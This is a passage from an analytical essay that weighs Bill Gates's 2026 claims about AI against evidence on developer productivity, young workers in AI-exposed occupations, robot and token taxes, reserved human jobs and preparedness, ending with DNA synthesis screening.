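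Any estimate of how much the missing tasks matter is guesswork. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* adjusts for the missing people and tasks, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, and still finds a speedup of only about 20%. Even at the most favourable end of METR's own range, the returning developers were 1.6 times as fast with AI. This was the best evidence from around the time Gates wrote, and it does not support a doubling of speed for the average developer.

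Companies report gains too, though their measures are less strict. Field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2025 that AI made them 50% more productive, and the number of code changes per engineer per day rose by 67%. *Vibe Coding* points out that figures like the 67% describe how much code people produce, which isn't the same as productivity.

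When AI helps a programmer write code faster, her colleagues may spend as much time checking it as she saved. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than output.

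The newest models have probably moved the average closer to Gates's figure. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If the older model already made a programmer 1.2 times as fast as she was without AI, a further gain of that size would make her about 2.2 times as fast.

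That sum is only an illustration, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI. The task also suited AI unusually well, since a computer can time a program and immediately show whether a change has helped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

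The best models still have trouble with less tidy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still save its user hours, but it can't replace the user.

Gates's figure of "at least twice" was too high for the average developer in January. By December it was probably true of some developers on some tasks, and it may be true of many more. The most useful measurement would compare work done with today's agents to work done without AI on ordinary projects, but METR's experience suggests that few programmers would now agree to take part.

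### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already reducing the demand for labour, the effect should be clearest in what economists call exposed occupations, where AI can do or speed up many of the tasks. The best-known study of these occupations is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). It uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track month by month who works for which firm and in what job.

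The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, covers millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy as a whole. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. If the number of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, for example, the number in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

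The 19% gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers have lost their jobs to AI. A small cut in staff can cause a large fall in hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and ten leave each year. It normally hires ten replacements, but if AI reduces the staff it needs to 97 next year, it hires only seven. Hiring has then fallen by 30% without the firm sacking anyone, and most of the harm falls on people looking for their first job.

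The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Young people's employment has fallen mostly in occupations where AI does tasks in place of workers. Where people mainly use it to help them work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits Gates's argument, since cheaper output can create jobs only if people still do part of the work.

Other researchers using other data find less of an effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly government survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same age group in earlier summers, because unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months. Their unemployment rate didn't jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and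 it didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but hadn't looked for one in the past four weeks, a group the official unemployment rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, but not in an exposed occupation, so she would add to the Stanford gap without appearing in Fairlie and Wu's figures. The government survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. But it seems to rule out the sudden jump that Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had feared for the class of 2026.

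The wider research is just as divided. Fairlie and Wu cite four studies, including the Stanford one, that find sizeable declines in exposed occupations, and four that find limited effects or favour other explanations. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that firms in France had cut permanent hires of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

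Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement related to it. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, some of whom may have been wrong about why they lost their jobs. The survey also misses people who would have been hired if a firm had advertised the job.

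In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, reviewed research from experiments, companies, online work platforms and surveys. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog, the ILO found real but uneven productivity gains and little large-scale displacement of workers so far, but was concerned about younger workers and job quality. Its findings are closer to Stanford's than the headlines about either suggest, because both point to stable total employment and possible difficulty for people starting their careers.

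### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Several things affected the American job market around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made it expensive for young technology companies to borrow and grow. Larger ones had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people shopped and worked online, and then found they had too many staff. A tax change in 2022 made American firms spread the deduction for software development over several years, which raised the cost of employing programmers until Congress reversed the change in 2025.

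Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap remained when they removed technology firms and computer occupations from the data, and when they allowed for how strongly higher interest rates affected different occupations and whether people could do the work from home. Over-hiring at technology companies is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, because the remaining firms, such as insurers and accountancy firms, had little connection with that boom.

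The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in September 2024, but the gap continued to widen. By the same measure, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) puts the gap at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. If high rates were the main cause, the gap should have stopped growing at some point, although firms can take a year or more to respond to cheaper borrowing.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the Stanford study's results. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so if demand for young graduates had fallen for some reason other than AI, employment in those occupations would still have fallen furthest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, the gap between more and less exposed occupations shrinks. They also acknowledge that some of the trends began before generative AI and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their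 findings "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

One part of the evidence has weakened. In the November 2025 version, the economists compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would affect both groups, and found a decline of 16%. With the newer data, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model when the economists account for each firm's overall hiring, as 冷眸 explains. A comparison within firms also can't show whether a company had hired too many junior programmers in particular.

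The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, objects that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies and would rather AI weren't blamed, but he has a point about 2023, when chatbots made frequent mistakes and few firms relied on them. But employers may still have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. AI may also have let experienced staff do more of the simple work they used to give to beginners, even if it couldn't do anyone's whole job.

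Hiring could also fall because fewer people leave their jobs, whether or not firms use AI. If seven of a firm's 100 employees leave in a year instead of ten, the firm needs to hire only seven replacements. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending in France, so lower turnover may explain part of the fall in hiring there. In Britain, graduate vacancies had fallen to their lowest level in a decade by August, according to a Guardian report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI and the future of humanity* (2026). But British employers had also been paying a higher payroll tax since April 2025.

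AI probably explains some of the gap for young Americans, because the simplest other explanations fail and the decline is largest where AI replaces tasks. It is still unclear how much of the gap AI explains. If AI is the main cause, the gap should grow as AI agents improve and eventually affect experienced workers too.

### Software, phone support and warehouses

Gates writes that AI is starting to disrupt demand for software developers, and that phone support and warehouse work are "not quite there yet". The data on developers only partly support this. The first version of the Stanford study found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of software developers and testers to rise by 15% between 2024 and 2034. It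 forecast a 6% fall for "computer programmers", a smaller group who mostly write code to other people's designs.

Growing demand is less likely to protect jobs in phone support. People call a helpline when something has gone wrong, and their broadband won't fail more often just because calls are cheaper to answer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents who answered customers by text chat, and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. If the number of problems stays the same, a company needs about 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The newest agents gained the most, but a company could still hire fewer of them.

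Some companies say they have gone further. Salesforce's chief executive said in September 2025 that AI had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support and had an interest in saying so. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, but began recruiting people again in 2025 because the quality of service had suffered. The US government forecasts that the number of American customer service workers will fall by only 5% by 2034.

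Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran a broader check in Denmark by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer support, to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects of more than about 2% on either pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their data end before capable agents became common, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the tools firms use now.

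Warehouse workers could be the most vulnerable of the three groups if robots become good enough. Warehouse handling might account for 5% of the price of a pair of shoes. If robots doubled output per worker and the shop passed on the saving, the shoes would cost only 2.5% less. Even if shoppers were very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 2, they would buy about 5% more shoes, and the warehouse would need 47% fewer workers.

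Amazon's plans resemble this calculation. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that internal documents showed the company hoping to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, which would otherwise need to grow by more than 600,000 people. Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture of its hiring. Warehouse employment is also hard to interpret because the industry expanded quickly to meet the pandemic surge in online shopping and shrank when the surge ended.

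Gates expects disruption in these two kinds of work to be "more immediate" once AI is capable enough. The elasticities support this expectation, although he doesn't make that argument. Software is the only industry where he gives a reason to expect demand to grow, and it may well be the exception. Many small firms, schools and clinics want custom software but can't afford it, while hardly anyone wants to call a helpline more often.

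### Whether this transition is different

By August, Gates no longer thought growing demand would protect most workers. He told The New York Times that past breakthroughs had created more jobs than they destroyed but that the AI era was "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He admitted this was "a hell of a claim", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In the past, displaced workers could move into work that machines couldn't do. Gates expects AI to spread through the whole economy at once, so that no industry has room for the people another has let go. If robots also become dexterous enough, people who lose office jobs won't be able to rely on manual work either.

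This argument also limits the exception for software. In the elasticity model, extra demand creates jobs because each additional website still takes some of a designer's time. If AI could do the whole job, customers might order many more websites without any designer working on them. Likewise, demand for code could be as elastic as Gates thinks and still not preserve programmers' jobs. SiliconANGLE lists software among the kinds of work that the August essay describes as at risk.

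Economists reply that people keep inventing new work. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so the fact that we can't name the jobs of 2050 is poor evidence that there won't be any. The OECD also expects AI to create new tasks and occupations while it automates old ones, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog. In Dixon's survey, about 6% of workers said they already had a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data for it or checking that a company's AI obeys the rules. Half as many said they had lost a job to AI.

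But new work doesn't always arrive fast enough. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how much automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States and how much new tasks restored it. From 1947 to 1987 the two effects were almost equal, each a little under 0.5% a year. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks restored only about half of that. So the balance had worsened long before ChatGPT, and the post-war decades that optimists cite may have been unusually good.

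Gates's position allows for new tasks to keep appearing, but it requires that AI learn them as quickly as people can. A firm that needs its AI's work checked will hire people to do it, but only until it trusts another AI to do the checking. AI companies are also trying to automate data labelling, one of the examples in Dixon's survey.

Even if AI can do their work better, people could still find jobs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one because typing would take time away from her cases. Similarly, if computing power is scarce, firms will use AI where it is worth most and leave other work to people. But that work may not pay well. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for a dollar, few employers will pay that person twenty. Workers have this protection only while AI is scarce or expensive, and its price has been falling quickly.

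Speed matters too, whichever side is right about the long run. If an occupation shrinks by 29%, as in the model with an elasticity of 0.5, and 3% of its workers retire each year, it can shrink in about 11 years by not replacing them. If the fall takes five years, employment drops by almost 7% a year, and many people will have to leave before they are ready. New industries may take longer than that to grow, and a displaced worker may need to move house or retrain to join one.

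The heads of AI companies disagree as much as the economists do. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The evidence up to mid-2026 contradicts the boldest predictions of job losses for this early stage. But it doesn't show that Huang is right, because it covers only AI that still needs supervision, and we can't infer from it what will happen when AI no longer does.

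Huxiu's *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* (2026) describes scenarios for 2030 that Anthropic's economists built. They divided occupations into tasks and varied how capable AI becomes, how many firms adopt it, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how quickly new tasks appear. In the mildest scenario, AI affects only about 4% of tasks. In the most extreme one, American unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among people who do cognitive work. That overall rate would be higher than in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, though nearly nine in ten people in the labour force would still have a job. These scenarios aren't forecasts, and they can't settle the dispute between Gates and the economists, because Anthropic had to assume how quickly new tasks appear.

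## How the gains could be shared

Gates's claim that everyone could gain from AI "in a mathematical sense" leaves open how society would share the gains. In Pringle's copy of the letter, he asks which policies would "best help spread the wealth" but names none. In August he was more specific and wanted taxes on AI tokens and robots to help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

### When winners could compensate losers

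In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks set out the idea behind Gates's phrase. They argued that a change makes a country richer overall if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off.

Suppose an accountancy firm employs ten bookkeepers at $60,000 each and its owner makes a profit of $200,000 a year. She buys an AI system for $60,000 a year and dismisses six bookkeepers. The firm does the same work for the same fees, so her profit rises by $300,000. The six find other jobs that pay $30,000 each, so together they lose $180,000 a year. The owner could compensate them in full and still be $120,000 better off. But nothing obliges her to, and if she doesn't, she makes $500,000 a year while the six earn half what they did before.

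The result also depends on whether the six workers find other work. If they stay unemployed, they lose $360,000, which is more than the owner gains. The firm produces no more than before, the AI uses $60,000 worth of chips and electricity, and six people produce nothing. A firm can therefore profit from AI that makes the country poorer, unless people value their free time highly. Gates's claim holds only if AI raises total output, either because displaced workers produce something else or because AI does useful work that nobody did before.

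Even when output rises, workers can wait a long time for their share. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms were replacing hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808.

### A shorter working week

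The shorter work week Gates mentions in the letter would give workers some of the gain as free time. If AI raises output per hour by 25%, people can produce as much in four days as they used to in five (4 × 1.25 = 5). An employer could then cut a day without cutting pay, but would give up the extra profit from AI. To keep that profit, the employer would have to cut pay by a fifth.

In 2025, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest study of the four-day week. They followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Compared with employees at 12 organisations that kept their usual hours, these employees became less burned out and more satisfied with their jobs, and their mental health improved. But the employers had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could most easily shorten the week. Office staff can save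 time by dropping meetings, but a hospital would have to hire more nurses to give its current ones Fridays off.

Gates now sees shorter hours mainly as a way to spread a limited amount of work among more people. He told GeekWire that he had worked through the idea with Claude, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to get the share of work reserved for humans up to 40%. For example, if the reserved jobs would employ 32% of workers for five days a week, they could employ 40% for four days (32 × 5 ÷ 4). Each worker would earn a fifth less unless somebody made up the difference. The workers sharing a job must also all be able to do it, so an unemployed bookkeeper couldn't take over some of a surgeon's hours.

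### What people get from work besides pay

Money alone may not compensate someone for losing a job. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August essay, Gates calls employment "a key source of dignity and social connection". He cites research linking factory closures to opioid deaths, but people in those towns lost income as well as work, so the research can't separate the effects of the two losses.

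Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, published in 2022. Some refugees got paid work, others got the same amount of money without working, and a comparison group got neither. Work improved people's mental well-being far more than the money did. Two-thirds of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay.

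That is strong evidence that work can matter for its own sake, though the refugees had few other ways to fill their days. Many pensioners live happily without jobs, perhaps because they have other things to do and nobody thinks less of them for not working.

People may not need a full-time job to get these benefits. In a 2019 study of British survey data, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that people who moved into work of up to eight hours a week gained about as much in mental health as those who moved into full-time work. Survey data can't fully rule out that healthier people find jobs more easily, but the result suggests that a much shorter week could preserve most of what Gates values about work.

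### Reserving work for people

Gates also hinted in the letter at keeping some areas free of AI. In August he called such work Human Reserved and compared it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. He would reserve some work because the human contact matters, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable. Gates describes the care his father received for Alzheimer's disease as "irreplaceably human". He would reserve other work because the people who do it, such as a 55-year-old who has spent his whole career in construction, can't easily change jobs.

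Jobs could be protected from AI permanently or temporarily. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates suggested childcare and jury service as work that people are clearly better suited to do. He would not ban AI from schools or hospitals, where staff could use it to get more done. In other occupations, governments could phase AI in over years or decades.

Similar rules already exist. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. Dockworkers on America's east coast have a contract that forbids fully automated port machinery until 2030.

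Customers, taxpayers or shareholders would pay for jobs reserved for people. In the August essay, Gates imagines a $10-an-hour robot replacing a $20-an-hour worker. Reserving that job for a person costs an extra $20,000 a year, assuming 2,000 hours of work. If the worker could have produced $15 an hour in another job, the country gives up $30,000 of output to save $20,000 on a robot. But if the worker would never have worked again, the country saves the cost of the robot and loses only the worker's free time. The case for protecting a worker near retirement is therefore stronger than the case for reserving the occupation permanently, and it weakens as robots get cheaper.

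Temporary protection also does little for young people, who so far show the clearest signs of harm, because a firm that is barred from replacing its older workers can still stop hiring new ones.

Gates doesn't say who should decide which jobs to reserve. A legislature would hear most from occupations with money and good lobbyists, so it might protect lawyers before warehouse workers. Patients might disagree with therapists about reserving therapy for humans if they could talk to an AI tonight but had to wait three months for a person. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) notes that Gates expects countries to choose differently. Japan might welcome robot carers because it has too few young people to look after the old.

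Companies would also have reasons to cheat. A company could pay a person to approve thousands of AI decisions a day and call the work human. An inspector would have to judge how much of the job the person was doing, which is much harder than checking the payroll.

Trade limits the idea further, because people can import cars but not childcare. If the United States reserved car assembly for people and other countries didn't, foreign cars would get cheaper and American factories could lose the jobs anyway. A government could tax such imports, as the European Union does with carbon-heavy steel and cement, but customs officers would need to know how much human labour went into every part. The tax also wouldn't help American factories sell abroad. Human Reserved therefore suits local services much better than manufacturing, even though Gates mentioned older factory workers to Axios as people he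 would protect.

Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" he could imagine initially reserving 40% of jobs for humans, but no more. Some of the other 60% would survive without protection, but reserving jobs would clearly need to be combined with other policies.

### How the tax system favours robots

Gates argues that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the whole cost of a robot at once. The contrast is a little misleading, because employers can also deduct wages from their taxable profit. The table compares an American worker paid $50,000 a year with a robot that costs $250,000 and lasts five years, which also works out to $50,000 a year. It applies the 21% federal tax on company profits and ignores the timing of the deductions.

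| Yearly cost to the employer | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or share of purchase price | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $3,825 | None |
| Saving on profit tax | −$11,303 | −$10,500 |
| Final cost | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The robot is about $3,000 a year cheaper after tax, or about $15,000 over five years, entirely because of the payroll tax. Writing off the robot at once, instead of in five yearly parts, is worth roughly another $4,800 at a 5% interest rate. So Gates is right that taxes favor the robot, but the payroll tax matters more than the write-off.

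The government also loses revenue when a machine replaces a worker. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

A robot tax equal to the payroll tax would remove the bias towards robots but save few jobs. Gates's $20-an-hour worker costs $21.53 with payroll tax. A 7.65% tax would raise the robot's cost from $10 to $10.77 an hour, and the employer would still choose the robot. The tax would have to be about 115% for the two to cost the same. Gates says only that a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little", which is fair. A tax at the payroll rate would mostly affect employers for whom a robot and a worker cost nearly the same.

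Economists have disliked the idea of a robot tax since Gates first raised it. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress" in 2017. Robert Seamans of New York University warned that it would discourage investment and, where robots help people work, also reduce hiring and wage growth. Gates replies that a society with so much innovation can accept "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. That is reasonable if the loss is small, but he gives neither a tax rate nor an estimate of the loss.

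Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the tax for another reason. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because productive companies expand (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). A token tax could also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, though Huang says he is happy for the very rich to pay more tax.

Economic models give Gates some support, though perhaps not for taxing AI yet. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI when people who do cognitive work begin to consider switching to manual jobs. A government that accepted this could design the tax now and introduce it only if pay for cognitive work fell far enough to make workers consider switching.

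### Etzioni's objections

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that taxing robots that replace workers makes sense. But he said that taxing tokens is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it measures effort rather than worker displacement. A chatbot that replaces a hundred support agents may use fewer tokens than a laboratory searching for a new antibiotic.

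The robot tax he prefers has much the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes the question "What counts as one robot?" A dishwasher, for example, also replaces labour. It is also hard to prove that a machine has replaced someone when a firm hires fewer people, and a new firm that opens with robots has never had a worker to replace. South Korea's so-called first robot tax avoided the problem by reducing a tax credit for investment in automation. An evaluation cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that this could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

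The best reply to Etzioni is that a tax can raise money without anyone measuring harm, as a sales tax does. His objection is much stronger against Gates's other aim, which is to slow job losses. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate moved to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve.

Raising money and protecting workers call for different taxes. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. Irwin and colleagues follow them and would tax only consumers' use, to avoid discouraging investment. A family that pays for a chatbot would pay the tax, while a company that replaces its call centre with AI would not. This may be a sensible way to raise money, but it would not protect the call centre's staff.

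Gates also wants the tax to spare beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education. A token looks the same whether a chatbot is helping a teacher or replacing one, so the tax office would have to rely on customers to report how they were using it.

Etzioni's other worry is that Americans would switch to Chinese models to avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues answer this well by proposing to charge the tax where the customer is. A Chinese company that sold tokens to an American would owe as much as OpenAI, just as foreign sellers of films and software already owe value-added tax on sales in Europe. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, since an AI company could understate it. But a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A tax on business use could also push a company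 to move its whole call centre abroad.

If token prices keep falling, a fixed tax per token would soon exceed the price of the tokens. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $1 and the tax were 10 cents, a 200-fold fall would leave the tax at 20 times the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill with this approach, which three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in August. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as building and child care. Linking the rates to unemployment is a good idea because the tax would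 be high only if Gates turns out to be right about jobs.

### Retraining, cash and public ownership

Gates wants the money to reach workers who lose jobs, hours or pay, and the communities where those losses are concentrated. Retraining has a mixed record. In a large American experiment in the 2010s, people offered money for training at job centres earned no more over the next two and a half years than people who got only advice and help with their job search. Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs with employers who are hiring have done better. But Gates writes that most new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn, which makes retraining less promising for older workers, such as someone aged 55.

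Wage insurance may suit older workers better. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for people over 50 who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. If they took a lower-paid job, the government paid half the difference in wages for up to two years, within a limit. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run. A version for AI should probably cover anyone who has lost a job, since few workers could prove that AI was the cause.

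Giving everyone cash is simpler but very expensive. Paying each American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI services would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per adult a year. A token tax can fund some help for displaced workers, but it can't come close to replacing wages unless the rate is far higher or AI becomes a far larger part of the economy.

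The effect on inequality also depends on how a government spends the money. In the model from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a token tax reduces inequality if the government shares the proceeds equally as cash. The tax reduces inequality less if the proceeds subsidise wages, and increases it if they subsidise AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders would instead make the public a part-owner of AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The idea came from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, and LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains how companies would pay such a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to a public fund, so the existing owners would keep half the company. Companies that make no profit could pay the tax because it wouldn't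 require any cash.

The LPE Project estimates the public's stake at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, every American would get about $800. The payments would grow if AI companies became as dominant as Gates expects and shrink if investors have overvalued them, so this plan ties the public's income to AI's success better than a token tax does. But investors would put less money into new companies if they expected to lose half of them. The government would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

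Few other countries could copy Sanders's proposal, because most have no leading AI company to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) contrasts the United States, where the profits stay in the country, with Britain, where they go to foreign owners as licence fees. A token tax that each country charges on its own customers would let Britain or Kenya collect some revenue. But in Kenya it would raise the price of the medical and farming advice that Gates wants to make cheap there. Some languages also need more tokens than others to express the same sentence, so their speakers would pay more tax for the same answer unless the government adjusted the rate.

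## How the technology could be governed

Taxes and reserved jobs would not stop someone from making a biological weapon with AI. On that danger, Gates asks in the letter only that people be "deliberate" about how they develop, govern and deploy the technology, and that they use 2026 to prepare. He gave more detail on 4 December in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the members who take their seats in January 2027. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the seven steps Gates wants them to take in their first 100 days: use AI in their own work, pay for trials of it in public services, create one office to direct AI policy, prepare for job losses, regulate the most powerful models, set standards for AI companions that children use, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks.

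### The pandemic warning of 2015

The letter's only example of preparation is the warning about pandemics that Gates gave in a TED talk in March 2015, when Ebola had killed about 10,000 people in West Africa. He said governments had spent huge sums on deterring nuclear war and very little on stopping epidemics. He asked for better health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical staff, plans for armies to move those staff and their supplies, exercises he called "germ games", and more research on vaccines and tests. He had no budget for these measures, but he was sure they would cost little compared with a flu pandemic, which the World Bank estimated could cost more than $3 trillion.

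Governments and foundations did some of what Gates had called for. The World Health Organization set up an emergencies programme in 2016. A year later the Gates Foundation, another charity and three governments put $460 million into CEPI, a new fund for vaccine research. But nobody built a medical reserve on the scale Gates had described, and in 2018 the White House closed its separate pandemic office. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness, found no country fully prepared.

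Gates writes in the letter that proper preparation would have made the suffering from Covid "dramatically less". Some evidence supports this. CEPI had paid for work at Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and the Oxford team adapted the same design to Covid within weeks. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly. It recorded fewer than 1,000 Covid deaths in 2020 among 52 million people. But plans and equipment don't help much if leaders won't use them. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness for epidemics, and still handled Covid badly.

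The pandemic comparison is a good guide to defence. Vaccines, spare hospital beds and disease monitoring are useful whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and they don't depend on controlling AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) takes this broad view of biological threats, with chapters on preventing an attack, detecting it, tracing who did it and recovering from it. In his December letter, Gates also asks for an early-warning system.

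Preparing for a pandemic is a poor guide to controlling AI itself. It mostly means buying things and training people, and hardly anyone objects to a pandemic exercise. Governing AI also means forbidding things that companies expect to make fortunes from. Preparations for AI also go out of date faster. A vaccine factory built in 2015 would still have been useful in 2020, but a rule written around the models of 2026 may need changing in a year.

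### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still needs the physical DNA. Most laboratories buy it from companies that make it to order. The customer submits a sequence, and the company's software compares it with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches one, a biologist reviews the order and checks who placed it. A virologist at a university with a suitable laboratory will probably get the DNA, but the company should refuse a stranger who can't explain what it is for, and may report him.

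Screening orders for synthetic DNA works however the buyer got the design, so it is one of the few measures that still help after a developer has released an open-weight model. But American law has never required every seller to do it. AI also makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that standard screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening also can't stop a group that steals a pathogen instead of making one.

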